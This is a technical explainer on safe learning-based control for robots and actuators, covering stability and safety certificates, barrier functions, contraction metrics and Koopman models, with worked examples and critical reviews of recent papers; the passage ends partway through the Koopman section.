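# Safe learning-based control: keeping stability and safety guarantees while a controller learns an uncertain system

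## Controlling a system while still learning how it behaves

Safe learning-based control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour their designers only partly know. The controller sends commands to the machine, measures the results and uses them to correct its mathematical model while the machine is working. If the model is wrong, the controller can make the machine unstable or drive it into an obstacle. The commands that would correct the model fastest are often those whose outcome is hardest to predict, and most of the field's theory addresses this problem.

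A robot arm that picks up a load of unknown weight is a typical case. Engineers fit the arm's model while it carries a familiar load. When it picks up something heavier, the forces between the joints change and the model is wrong, but the arm still has to move between the obstacles around it. *ASACK* (Sah, Singh and Keshavan, 2026) describes this as routine in flexible manufacturing and notes the same failure in drones that meet wind gusts. The problem is old. In *An Adaptive Controller for Enhancing Operator Performance During Teleoperation*, Carignan, Tarrant and Mosier tested an arm that adjusted its own parameters while it handled payloads of unknown mass and inertia, with a human operator steering it through a second, similar arm. Recent work has the harder goal of proving that the arm will miss the obstacles while its model is still wrong.

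The state x is the list of numbers that describe the machine at a given moment (for a robot arm, the joint angles and speeds), and the input u is the command that the controller sends, such as motor torques. Time runs in steps, and a rule x_next = f(x, u) gives the machine's next state. A controller is a second rule, u = k(x), which sets the input based on the current state. The machine and its controller together form the closed loop, x_next = f(x, k(x)), which follows exactly one path from each starting state.

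Nobody knows the true dynamics f exactly. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split f into a model f̂ that engineers can derive from physics and an unknown error, so that x_next = f̂(x, u) + d. The gap between f̂ and f is called the model mismatch. Its effect at a given step, d, is a disturbance because it moves the machine as an outside push would. Unlike a gust of wind, this disturbance depends on the state x and the input u, so the controller's own actions affect how wrong its model is. For example, an unmodelled load on a robot arm causes larger prediction errors when the arm accelerates hard.

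### Stability and safety are separate properties

Stability means, roughly, that a system returns to its target after a push. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the technical sense of safety to Leslie Lamport, who used it in 1977 to reason about whether computer programs are correct. Safety requires that bad things never happen, and liveness requires that good things eventually do. For a machine, the bad thing is leaving the set of allowed states, and the good thing is reaching the target.

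Neither safety nor convergence to a target implies the other. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a target at x = 0, with a wall at x = 0.3 m. If the closed loop is x_next = −0.5x, each step carries the gripper across the target to half its previous distance. From x = −1, the next positions would be 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125. This sequence converges to the target, but the first step would take the gripper past the wall. If the closed loop is instead x_next = −x, a gripper that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, avoiding the wall but never settling at the target.

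The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, a function V(x) that equals zero at the target, is positive everywhere else and falls at every step of the closed loop. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare it to going downhill. It lets the engineer check a single step instead of computing whole trajectories. For the first gripper, V = x² works, since V(x_next) = 0.25x². V falls to a quarter of its value even on the step that goes through the wall, because V does not depend on where the wall is.

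Many nonlinear systems return to their target only from some starting states, which together make up the region of attraction. For example, each step of the system x_next = 0.5x + 0.5x³ multiplies V = x² by 0.25(1 + x²)², which is below 1 exactly when |x| < 1. The state therefore converges to zero from any start in that interval and diverges if |x| > 1. Tedrake (2009) calls the boundary between two such regions a separatrix.

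If the coefficient of x³ is really 0.8 but the model has it as 0.5, the true region of attraction is only |x| < 0.79. Starting from x = 0.9, the model predicts 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, but the real system goes to 1.03, 1.40, 2.89. A stability proof is therefore reliable only if it allows for enough model error. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow for this error by requiring V to decrease even under the least favourable dynamics inside the model's confidence interval.

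The corresponding idea for safety is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Engineers write the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the gripper, h(x) = 0.3 − x, the distance left to the wall. Ames and colleagues call a closed loop safe when the safe set is forward invariant.

The two ideas overlap. If V falls everywhere on the set where V ≤ c, that set is forward invariant, and if it also fits inside the safe set, a single Lyapunov function proves both stability and safety. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive as a general method because it also makes every smaller level set invariant. The arm could then never move away from its target, as measured by V, to get round an obstacle.

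Researchers also define "safe" differently. Berkenkamp and colleagues call a system safe if it stays in its region of attraction, so that it can always recover. Ames and colleagues, and Sah and colleagues, call it safe if it stays where h(x) ≥ 0. A robot arm among obstacles needs the first kind of safety to finish its task and the second to avoid a collision.

### Planning ahead, with a limit on the approach to danger

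In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state at each step and uses the model to predict the next N states under candidate sequences of inputs. It searches for the lowest-cost sequence that respects the limits on states and inputs. The cost is typically the squared distance from the target plus a penalty for effort. The controller sends the first input to the motors, discards the rest, and plans again from the newly measured state. Replanning corrects much of the model error because each plan starts from the arm's actual state. Within a plan, however, the error accumulates from step to step, and Sah and colleagues give this as a main reason why tracking gets worse under an unknown load.

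The simplest way to put the wall into such a plan is to require h(x) ≥ 0 at each predicted state. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, object that this constraint has no effect until the obstacle comes within reach of the planning horizon, so the robot reacts late. A longer horizon helps, at the price of more computation. Their alternative uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function h whose rate of decrease the controller has to limit:

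h(x_next) ≥ (1 − α) h(x), with α above 0 and at most 1.

Each step may use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. With α = 0.2 and a starting margin of 1 m, the margin must be at least 0.8 m after one step, 0.64 m after two and 0.51 m after three. The maximum permitted approach speed falls as the system nears the wall, and the lower bound on the margin never drops below zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Setting α = 1 reduces the condition to h(x_next) ≥ 0.

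The condition builds on a result from the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary. A CBF extends this requirement from the boundary to the whole set. The condition also brings the system back if noise pushes it slightly outside. At h = −0.1 with α = 0.2, for example, it requires h to be at least −0.08 at the next step. Ames and colleagues prove a continuous-time version of this property, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats it as a stronger guarantee than invariance alone, and often a desirable one.

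Zeng and colleagues point out that a small α keeps the robot further from danger but can leave the planner with no admissible plan, while a large α may leave the constraint with no effect. Finding a plan at one step also does not ensure that one will exist at the next. Their paper discusses feasibility only qualitatively and does not give a general proof of stability. They tested the method only in simulation, on an obstacle-avoidance problem and a car race.

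The barrier condition protects the machine only if the machine actually reaches the predicted state x_next. Suppose the gripper is 0.10 m from the wall and the plan brings it to 0.08 m, the closest that α = 0.2 allows. A prediction error of 0.10 m toward the wall would then put it 0.02 m into the wall. The standard remedy is to make the constraint stricter by an amount δ, called the tightening, that covers the error. To set δ, a learning controller needs a bound on its model's error.

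### Why good tracking teaches little

If the model learns only from the data the arm produces as it works, it may never identify the system. Suppose the gripper's position x follows x_next = ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and the controller applies u = −0.5x. Then x_next = (a − 0.5b)x, so the measurements determine only a − 0.5b. If the position halves at each step, a = 1 and b = 1 fit the data perfectly, but so do a = 2 and b = 3. No amount of further data from this controller will distinguish these two systems, yet they behave very differently under the more aggressive rule u = −x. The first reaches the target in one step, while the second swings back and forth forever.

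To tell the two candidates apart, the controller has to add a term that is not proportional to the state, u = −0.5x + w. Both candidates then give x_next = 0.5x + bw, so b can be calculated from the measured motion. But b also determines how far w moves the gripper. If the gripper starts at rest at the target, w = 0.2 moves it 0.2 m if b = 1, but 0.6 m if b = 3, far enough to hit the wall.

Sah and colleagues describe the same conflict at full scale. A tracking controller minimises error and effort, which makes the arm's motion smooth and repetitive. Successive measurements become highly correlated, and parameter estimation stalls even when the update rule is mathematically sound. The data must keep covering every direction in which the model has unknown parameters, a condition control theorists call persistent excitation. *Nonlinear fuzzy observer for payload estimation in physical human-robot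 interaction*, a thesis about robots that help people carry unfamiliar cargo, seeks an alternative to a well-known adaptive method because that method depends on persistent excitation.

Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021), in *Active Learning in Robotics*, distinguish passive learning, which fits a model to the data it has, from active learning, which chooses actions for the data they will produce. They note that informative movement often does not look productive or orderly. They also cite a result from learning theory that active learners can almost always match passive ones with exponentially fewer samples. This result probably overstates the benefit for robots, because it comes from a setting in which the learner only asks questions about data, while a robot has to move to collect data and may break something in the process.

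Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe exploration is impossible without assumptions. Theirs are fairly demanding: the dynamics must not change abruptly between neighbouring states, the model's confidence intervals must contain the true dynamics, and an initial controller must already work in some small region. Starting from that region, their algorithm takes measurements only at points from which the system can recover, and it enlarges the region as uncertainty falls. They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell over during learning. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, combines pessimism about safety with optimism about where to explore. Its agent heads for informative states that it may not be able to reach, and learns on the way.

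Smooth dynamics is the assumption that a robot arm can most easily violate. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the governing equations switch suddenly when a robot goes from free motion to impact or sliding, so a single Lyapunov or barrier function often stops being valid on contact.

### Once round the loop

A complete controller consists of a model, an error bound, a planner, sensors and an update rule, each feeding the next. The gripper is simple enough to work through one round with numbers. In this example, it starts at rest at the target, 0.3 m from the wall. The engineers know only that b lies between 1 and 3, and they set α = 0.5.

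1. The model takes the midpoint, b = 2, and gives the planner a prediction: an extra input w will move the gripper by 2w.
2. The error bound gives the planner the tightening. Since b may be off by 1 either way, the prediction may be off by δ = w.
3. The planner requires the barrier condition to hold with that much to spare, 0.3 − 2w ≥ 0.5 × 0.3 + w. This caps w at 0.05, and the planner sends that value to the motor.
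4. The sensor, accurate to 5 mm, measures a position of 0.05 m and passes it to the update rule.
5. The update rule compares this with the predicted 0.10 m and corrects b to 1. Given the sensor's accuracy, b must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the model gets a new value and δ shrinks to 0.1w.

Once the gripper is back at the target, the same condition allows w up to 0.136, nearly three times as much as before. The planning objective also has to reward information. A planner that minimized only tracking error would have chosen w = 0 in step 3, since the gripper was already where it should be, and b would have stayed unknown.

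The loop can also get stuck. A wide error bound permits only small inputs, which produce movements that are hard to tell from sensor noise. If the sensor had been accurate only to 5 cm, the same reading would have left b anywhere between 1 and 2, and the next w could have risen only to 0.075. The problem is harder for real controllers because they estimate many parameters at once, and the true values may drift, as they do in changing wind. Sah and colleagues add that each update changes the model after a plan has been based on it, so their error bound has to cover the change as well as the remaining mismatch.

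The word "contraction" has two meanings here. State contraction means that any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other exponentially at a rate λ. In the general case, distance is measured by a contraction metric, which can vary with the state. Parameter-error contraction means that each update shrinks the error in the model's parameters by a factor ρ below 1, the sense in which Sah and colleagues call their update rule contractive. A system can have one without the other. For example, under u = −0.5x with no extra input, the state contracts because the distance between any two gripper trajectories halves at every step, but the error in a and b may never shrink.

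## How contraction bounds the distance between trajectories

A planner that works with an imperfect model has to know how far the real machine can stray from its plan. State contraction, called "contraction" here, lets it calculate a bound on that distance. If the closed loop's trajectories converge at a known rate and the model error is limited, the actual trajectory stays within a known distance of the planned one, and the planner can keep at least that far from every obstacle. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out the theory in 1998.

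### From neighbouring trajectories to distant ones

The theory is simplest in continuous time, where ẋ stands for the rate at which the state changes and the closed loop obeys ẋ = f(x, t). Take two trajectories a tiny gap δx apart. The gap changes at the rate

δẋ = A δx, with A = ∂f/∂x,

where A is the matrix of slopes of f at the current state. The squared size of the gap is V = δxᵀM(x)δx. The matrix M(x) is the contraction metric, which sets how heavily a difference in each direction counts. It has to be symmetric and make V positive for every nonzero gap. If M is the identity matrix I, V is the ordinary squared distance. Differentiating V gives

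V̇ = δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)δx.

If Ṁ + AᵀM + MA ≤ −2λM at every state, then V̇ ≤ −2λV whatever the gap's direction. V therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the size of the gap, √V, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt).

To bound the distance between two distant trajectories, we can join them by a curve and divide it into short pieces, each connecting neighbouring trajectories. Every piece shrinks at rate λ or faster, so the whole curve does too. The distance between the trajectories is the length of the shortest curve joining them, so it is at most the length of this curve. The argument requires the curve to stay in the region where the inequality holds.

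For example, the system ẋ = −x − x³ + u has slope −1 − 3x², which is never above −1, so with M = 1 it contracts at rate 1 or faster. We can check this directly, since the gap e between two trajectories x₁ and x₂ obeys ė = −(1 + x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²)e, and x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is never negative. If the trajectories start at 1 and 2, the gap initially closes at rate 8. When both are near zero, the rate is about 1.

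The input u drops out of this calculation because both trajectories receive the same input. With u = 2 every trajectory settles at x = 1, and with u = 10 at x = 2. If u keeps oscillating, the trajectories never settle, but they still converge to one another. Contraction can therefore be used without knowing the target in advance, whereas the Lyapunov function V = (x − 1)² works for u = 2 but not once u changes. Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, chose contraction over Lyapunov and barrier functions for this reason. In their experiment, both the force the machine had to follow and the controller's settings changed during training.

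Ordinary distance is often the wrong measure. In the two-state system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, every trajectory goes to zero. But two trajectories that start 1 apart in x₂ alone move apart at first, reaching a distance of about 1.5 after one second, because the difference in x₂ feeds into x₁. The inequality therefore fails with M = I. It holds with λ = 0.5 if M = diag(1, 16), which makes a difference in x₂ count four times as much as an equal difference in x₁.

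This has a price when the result goes back into ordinary distance. If mI ≤ M ≤ m̄I at every state, then

|δx(t)| ≤ √(m̄/m) · e^(−λt) · |δx(0)|.

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, describe √(m̄/m) as the overshoot. In the example it equals 4, so the bound allows the gap to grow fourfold before it shrinks, but the actual gap peaks at about 1.5.

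### The tube around a planned trajectory

Let x* be the trajectory that the model predicts. The real machine follows the same equation plus a disturbance d, the model error, whose size is at most D. Let ℓ be the length of the shortest curve from x* to the real state x, measured with M. Contraction shrinks ℓ at rate λ, while the disturbance pushes one end of the curve and so lengthens it by at most √m̄·D per second:

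ℓ̇ ≤ −λℓ + √m̄·D.

The two effects balance at ℓ = √m̄·D/λ. Since ℓ is at least √m times the ordinary distance, the final error satisfies

|x − x*| ≤ √(m̄/m) · D/λ.

If the real and planned trajectories start at the same state, the bound holds from the beginning. The region within this distance of the planned trajectory is called the tube. In *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, Zhao, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2021) give the same formula with an extra factor for how strongly the disturbance acts on the state, and credit it to earlier work.

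With m̄/m = 4, λ = 2 and D = 0.3, the tube has a radius of √4 × 0.3/2 = 0.3. If the radius is in metres and a gripper's target is 0.3 m from a wall, the tube reaches the wall. If learning halves D, the radius falls to 0.15 m, which leaves 0.15 m between the tube and the wall. Because the radius is proportional to D, this is the most direct connection between learning and safety margin in the theory.

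The formula often overestimates the error because it uses one contraction rate for the whole region. For ẋ = −x − x³ + u with D = 0.3, it gives a radius of 0.3 everywhere. The largest lasting error is 0.28 near x = 0, but only 0.023 near x = 2, where the system contracts much faster.

The choice of metric also affects the tube's width, because a faster certified rate usually needs a more lopsided M. For the two-state example and a diagonal metric, the smallest possible √(m̄/m) is 2/(1 − λ). Certified rates of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a tube of 22D. The tube is narrowest at λ = 0.5, where it is 8D. A constant disturbance can produce an error of 4.2D, so even the best tube of this type is nearly twice as wide as needed for that disturbance.

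Contraction does not itself enforce state constraints. If the planned path goes through a wall, the real trajectory converges to that path, so the planner has to enforce the constraints. Zhao and colleagues do this by shrinking the set of allowed states by the radius of the tube and planning x* inside the smaller set. They also shrink the set of allowed inputs, because the feedback needs part of the input range to counteract the disturbance. Their tubes hold for any trajectory that satisfies the model, so the controller can replan without computing new ones, and model predictive controllers can build on the same idea.

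### Control contraction metrics

The analysis so far took the closed loop as given. In 2017 Ian Manchester and Slotine turned the theory into a method for designing controllers for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u. A control contraction metric (CCM) is a metric for which some feedback makes the closed loop contract.

For such a system the gap between neighbours obeys δẋ = Aδx + Bδu. If the feedback responds to a small gap with δu = K(x)δx, the contraction inequality is the same as before with A + BK in place of A. The designer now has to find M and K together, and because the two multiply each other, a direct search is hard. The standard trick is to search for W = M⁻¹ and Y = KW instead. The inequality becomes

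AW + WAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ − Ẇ + 2λW ≤ 0,

which is linear in W and Y once λ is fixed. The search is then a convex problem, which solvers handle reliably, and the designer repeats it for several values of λ.

Cho and colleagues also give two conditions for testing W without choosing a feedback. First, in the directions that the input cannot push, the system must contract at rate λ without control input. Second, the metric must vary so that the first condition does not depend on the input, which is unknown until the controller has been designed. In the stricter version that Zhao and colleagues use, if the inputs act directly only on the last few states (speeds, for example), W must not depend on those states.

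The matrix K(x) gives the response to a tiny gap. For a gap of ordinary size, the controller adds up these responses along the shortest path γ from the planned state to the real one, with distance measured by M:

u = u* + ∫₀¹ K(γ(s)) γ′(s) ds.

For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ + u has slope −1 + 3x², so neighbouring trajectories separate wherever |x| > 0.58. The gain K = −3x² makes the slope −1 everywhere. With one state, the shortest path is the interval from x* to x, and integrating K along it gives u = u* − (x³ − x*³). The tracking error e = x − x* then satisfies ė = −e for any trajectory the planner chooses.

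With several states and a metric that varies, the shortest path has no formula, so the controller has to find it by solving a small optimisation problem at each control step. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is much easier than nonlinear model predictive control, because the path does not have to obey the dynamics. They also describe how to avoid the integral by letting the controller at each moment choose any input that makes the distance shrink fast enough.

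Finding the metric is harder, because the inequality has to hold at every state, which imposes infinitely many constraints. One approach is to check the inequality on a grid of states. With 20 points per axis, the grid has 400 points for two state variables but about 10¹³ for ten. Another is sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. According to Cho and colleagues, the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the method may require polynomial dynamics. A third option, the Koopman approach, is to look for coordinates in which the system is nearly linear. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to finding a contraction metric.

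An ordinary CCM also doesn't account for where the disturbance enters the system. Zhao and colleagues do this by searching for W and Y together with the smallest factor α such that a disturbance of size up to D moves a chosen quantity by at most αD. The designer can choose position alone, for instance, which gives a narrower tube around the path but allows larger speed errors, which don't cause collisions. They prove that, under some conditions on how the disturbance enters, this method can always match or improve on the earlier formula. They tested it in simulations of a planar vertical take-off aircraft and a quadrotor. The method requires the equations of motion and the bound D, which a learning controller lacks.

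### Metrics that a neural network learns

A neural network can compute M from the state. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds M as μI + RᵀR, where the network outputs R and μ is a small positive number, so M is a valid metric for any R. Training then reduces the amount by which the contraction inequality fails at sampled states. Sun, Jha and Fan (2021) trained a metric and a controller together this way, and their method, C3M, is a common baseline for newer methods.

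The reliability of the resulting certificate depends on how it was checked. A low training loss means that the inequality nearly holds, on average, at the sampled states. It doesn't check the states between samples, and in high dimensions most states are far from any sample. For example, 100,000 samples of a ten-state quadrotor are about as dense as a grid with three points on each axis. A statistical guarantee limits how often a new trajectory will exceed a bound, provided that the trajectory comes from the same source as those used to set the bound. A formal proof covers every state in a region of the model, but it applies to the real machine only if the model describes that machine accurately.

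Li and colleagues produced formal proofs of contraction for discrete-time systems, where contraction means that each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by a factor below 1. (With λ = 2 and a step of 0.05 s, the factor is 0.905.) The usual matrix inequality uses the derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics, but these don't exist everywhere for the many neural controllers built from ReLU units, because a ReLU's output has a kink. Li and colleagues instead check that, for every state x and every state y within a small distance of it, one step shrinks the distance between them, measured by M, by the required factor. They prove, again using a curve between the two states, that if this holds for nearby pairs, it holds for all pairs in the region.

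Their procedure starts with a Lyapunov function that proves that trajectories cannot leave a certain region. Without this proof, a guarantee about pairs of trajectories inside the region would no longer hold once one of them left. The training algorithm then searches for pairs that fail the test and trains the metric on them, while it enlarges the region in ten stages. The last step uses α,β-CROWN, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to compute a guaranteed bound on the test for every state in a box. If the bound is too loose to decide whether the test holds, the program splits the box and tries again.

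| System | Region of attraction verified, neural metric | Same, constant metric | Verification time, neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 h |

These percentages come from proofs rather than tests, so contraction holds everywhere in the verified region as long as the equations are right. But all four systems have only two states and exactly known equations, and none of them is a physical machine. A metric that varies with the state clearly does better than a constant one, which covers at most a third of the region.

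Their training advice also conflicts with keeping the tube narrow. They recommend against strong regularisation of the network because it pushes M towards a constant multiple of I, which makes contraction harder to achieve. But a less constrained metric can have a larger ratio m̄/m, and the tube widens with the square root of that ratio. A large verified region may therefore come with a tube too wide to be useful.

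Cho and colleagues combine a learned metric with reinforcement learning, in which a controller, called the policy, tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. They object that many inputs satisfy the contraction inequality at a given moment, and C3M does not favour those that keep the error small over the whole path. In their algorithm, CARL, one network learns the metric M from an approximate model of the robot. The policy receives the reward 1/(1 + eᵀMe), where e is the tracking error, so the reward is highest when the error is zero. The policy learns with a widely used algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

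They prove that the policy with the highest possible expected reward brings the tracking error to zero, if a contracting policy exists. PPO is not guaranteed to find that policy, so the theorem supports the design of the reward more than it certifies any particular trained network. A second theorem proves exponential convergence when the discount factor (the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one) is below e^(2λ̃Δt) − 1, where Δt is the time step and λ̃ is a contraction rate between zero and the target rate λ. For their wheeled robot, with λ = 0.5 and ten control steps per second, that limit is below 0.106. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the theorem does not cover the experiments at that target rate.

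Their third theorem uses conformal prediction to give a statistical bound. They run calibration trajectories that were not used to fit the model, record the largest model error on each, and take a high quantile Q of these values. Q replaces D in the tube formula, so with a chosen probability, the averaged tracking error is at most √m̄·Q/λ. The bound requires the calibration errors and the error under the contracting policy to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if a different policy collected the calibration data and visited different states.

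The average is a bigger problem. As printed, it is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of steps. For a constant error of 1 m, this gives 0.1 m after 100 steps and 0.01 m after 10,000. The average tends to zero for any bounded error, so the inequality does not limit the size of the error and therefore does not give a tube.

The measured performance is good. Cho and colleagues scored each method by its accumulated tracking error relative to the initial error, so lower is better. On a simulated six-state aircraft, CARL scored 7.5, against 12.7 for PPO without the learned metric and 29.6 for C3M. On a simple car, CARL and C3M scored nearly the same, at about 1.07 and 1.06. On the quadrotor, CARL, PPO and two linear controllers scored between 5.5 and 5.9, and the differences were well within the confidence intervals. The learned metric seems to help most on the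 aircraft and hardly at all on the quadrotor.

### Certificates on real robots

Legged robots are a much harder case because they have many states and their feet keep making and breaking contact. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a policy that keeps a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in a handstand on a moving platform. A second network learns a metric from the full simulated state, including the position and velocity of the robot's body, which the policy does not receive. Training adds a penalty wherever V̇ + αV rises above a small negative margin. The robot runs only the policy.

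The robot had to stay within a circle of 0.8 m radius. In the results table, ContractionPPO had no failures in 2,500 episodes, while plain PPO failed in 99%, an adaptive method called RMA in 20%, and another recent method, TumblerNet, in 100%. The paper's text gives different average failure rates, 10% for ContractionPPO, 89% for PPO and 38% for RMA, and doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, ContractionPPO failed much less often than the other methods. A version with M fixed to the identity failed every time in the table, which suggests that the penalty helps and that it has to come from a learned metric. Zinage and colleagues also tested the robot in a wind tunnel at speeds up to 9.6 m/s, and it stayed inside the circle although it had never trained in wind.

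The paper also claims a proof, but it is wrong as printed. The main theorem subtracts α from a sum of constants that describe how steep the dynamics, the policy and the metric can be, and if the result is negative, the system is supposed to contract at rate α. But α enters the contraction inequality with a plus sign, because faster convergence is harder to achieve. With the sign reversed, every system passes the test if the designer chooses a large enough α. For example, the constants of the unstable system ẋ = x add up to 2 when M = 1, so it passes with α = 3, although neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially.

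The tube formula also contains a smaller error. It divides by α, but V̇ ≤ −αV guarantees only that distances shrink at rate α/2, so λ equals α/2 and the tube should be twice as wide. Zinage and colleagues do not report α or the constants, so a reader cannot repeat the check with the correct signs. They also assume smooth dynamics, but the dynamics are not smooth when a foot lands on a platform. For systems that switch between contact modes, Zhang and colleagues suggest several Lyapunov functions or a certificate that depends on the current mode. The handstands are therefore strong experimental evidence for the training method, but the paper does not certify that the robot is stable.

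All of these policies learned in simulation. Maitan and colleagues went on to train one on the real machine, a hydraulic cylinder that presses against a stiff spring. Hydraulics are a demanding test because a small error in the valve current can produce a very large force. The basic controller cancels the known nonlinear behaviour and corrects the remaining force error with two gains, one for the present error and one for the accumulated error. The policy, already trained in simulation, adjusts these gains while the machine runs.

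A filter between the controller and the valve computes the smallest change to the valve current that makes the contraction inequality hold. The metric comes from a network that Maitan and colleagues trained on simulated runs so that the left side of the inequality would tend to be negative on stable runs and positive on unstable ones.

No theorem shows that the filter guarantees contraction. Contraction requires the inequality to hold for gaps in every direction of the eight-dimensional state, but the filter checks only the direction of the force error, so satisfying the inequality there at every time step would not prove contraction. In one test, the researchers set the gains at random, many of them with the wrong sign. The system became unstable without the filter but stayed stable with it, and the average correction was 0.3% of the maximum output. The inequality failed at about 75% of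 time steps before the correction and at 37.5% after it. (The paper describes these percentages as steps at which the certificate was "verified", but the average values next to them fit only if the percentages count violations.) Maitan and colleagues conclude that the filter ensured contraction, but a negative average does not support that conclusion if more than a third of the steps still violate the condition.

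The filter could not prevent instability when the proportional gain exceeded 100. Maitan and colleagues suspect that the cause was sensor noise, which was scarce in the training data, or that the filter was too slow at 100 corrections per second. They then limited the gains the policy could choose, with a maximum of 90 for the proportional gain, so part of the safety during training came from a limit unrelated to contraction. They still report much less oscillation than in training without the filter.

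The improvement in performance was modest. For a 300 N sine-wave force at 2 Hz, the policy trained on the machine had a typical error of 11.3 N, compared with 13.0 N for both the policy trained in simulation and a controller with fixed gains. At 0.5 Hz the fixed-gain controller did clearly better, with an error of 3.3 N against 5.5 N. The study does show that a policy can train on powerful hardware with such a filter without losing control of the machine, though only on one actuator and within a restricted range of gains.

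### A certified model and a different machine

A metric certified for a model may fail for the true system. Suppose the model is again ẋ = −x − x³ + u, which contracts at rate 1, but the real machine has an extra term 2x, so the true system is ẋ = x − x³ + u. With u = 0, a trajectory that starts at 0.1 converges to 1, and one that starts at −0.1 converges to −1. The gap between them grows from 0.2 toward 2, even though the certificate was correct for the model.

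The tube formula still holds here, but convergence fails. As long as |x| stays below 1, the missing term is at most 2, so D = 2 and the tube around zero has a radius of 2, which contains both trajectories. A bound on the size of the model error is enough to limit how far the machine can be from the plan. To show that the machine itself contracts, the designer also needs a bound on the error's slope, meaning how quickly the error changes from one state to the next. With a constant metric, the contraction rate falls by at most √(m̄/m) times the largest slope. In the earlier example with m̄/m = 4 and λ = 2, a slope of 0.5 could reduce the rate to 1, and a slope of 1 could remove the guarantee. A metric that varies with the state adds another term, because the disturbance also changes M along the trajectory.

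Cho and colleagues have some experimental evidence of this problem. They fitted one set of models to data from all over the state space and another to data from near a few reference paths, which is closer to what a working robot collects. On a simulated car, C3M's score worsened from 1.06 with the broad data to 10.8 with the narrow data. The score of CARL, which uses the model to train the metric but not to optimise the policy directly, went only from 1.07 to 1.47. On a real wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, C3M failed to follow the path at all, although it had direct access to the model identified from that robot's own data. CARL followed the path from all five starting positions. Cho and colleagues tested only one path on the robot and did not establish whether the metric or the controller was at fault, but C3M's only certificate was a low training loss, which did not prevent the failure.

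A controller that learns during operation changes its model after contraction has been certified. If verifying a two-state system takes between one minute and six hours, proving contraction again after every update is currently impractical. The practical alternative is to keep the metric and treat the updated model's remaining error as part of the disturbance d. The tube then shrinks as learning reduces the bound D, without a new proof. This works only if the controller has a reliable value for D that holds everywhere the machine might go inside the tube, including states it has not visited yet.

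## Koopman models and how far they can be trusted

The contraction inequality is hard to check for a nonlinear system because the system's slopes change from state to state. In a linear system they are the same everywhere, so one check covers every state. A Koopman model uses a longer state vector to describe a nonlinear system with a linear rule, which engineers can fit to measurements with ordinary least squares. The linearity and the simple fit both suit a controller that has to learn quickly. The rule is rarely exact, though, so a planner can rely on it only with a bound on its error.

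### A linear rule for a nonlinear system

Consider a system with two states, where x⁺ is short for x_next:

x₁⁺ = a·x₁ and x₂⁺ = b·x₂ + c·x₁².

The term x₁² makes it nonlinear. But x₁² follows a linear rule of its own, since (x₁²)⁺ = a²·x₁². If the model keeps track of the three numbers z = (x₁, x₂, x₁²), it becomes

z₁⁺ = a·z₁, z₂⁺ = b·z₂ + c·z₃ and z₃⁺ = a²·z₃,

or z⁺ = Az for short. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the original system goes from (1, 0) to (0.9, 1) and then to (0.81, 1.31). The longer vector goes from (1, 0, 1) to (0.9, 1, 0.81) and then to (0.81, 1.31, 0.66). The first two entries agree at every step, with no approximation.

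The lifting map ψ turns x into z, and its components form the model's dictionary. The idea goes back to Bernard Koopman, who proposed in the 1930s to follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator 𝒦 takes a function g and returns the function that gives g's value one step later, (𝒦g)(x) = g(f(x)). It is linear even when f is not, because the next value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their next values.

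Every system therefore has an exact linear description, but in general it involves infinitely many functions. A finite matrix A is exact only if the next value of each function in the dictionary is a linear combination of the current values of the dictionary's functions. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) calls such a dictionary Koopman-invariant.

Most dictionaries lack some of the functions a linear model needs to predict their own next values exactly. An example is the system x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, which returns to zero from any start with |x| < 1. Predicting the next value of x requires x³. The next value of x³ is (0.5x + 0.5x³)³, which contains x⁵, x⁷ and x⁹, and the next value of x⁹ contains powers up to 27. However many powers the engineer adds, predicting the highest one requires still higher powers.

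### Linear and bilinear models

An input causes trouble even in the example with an exact lifting. Suppose a motor pushes on x₁, so that x₁⁺ = a·x₁ + u. Then

(x₁²)⁺ = a²·x₁² + 2a·x₁·u + u².

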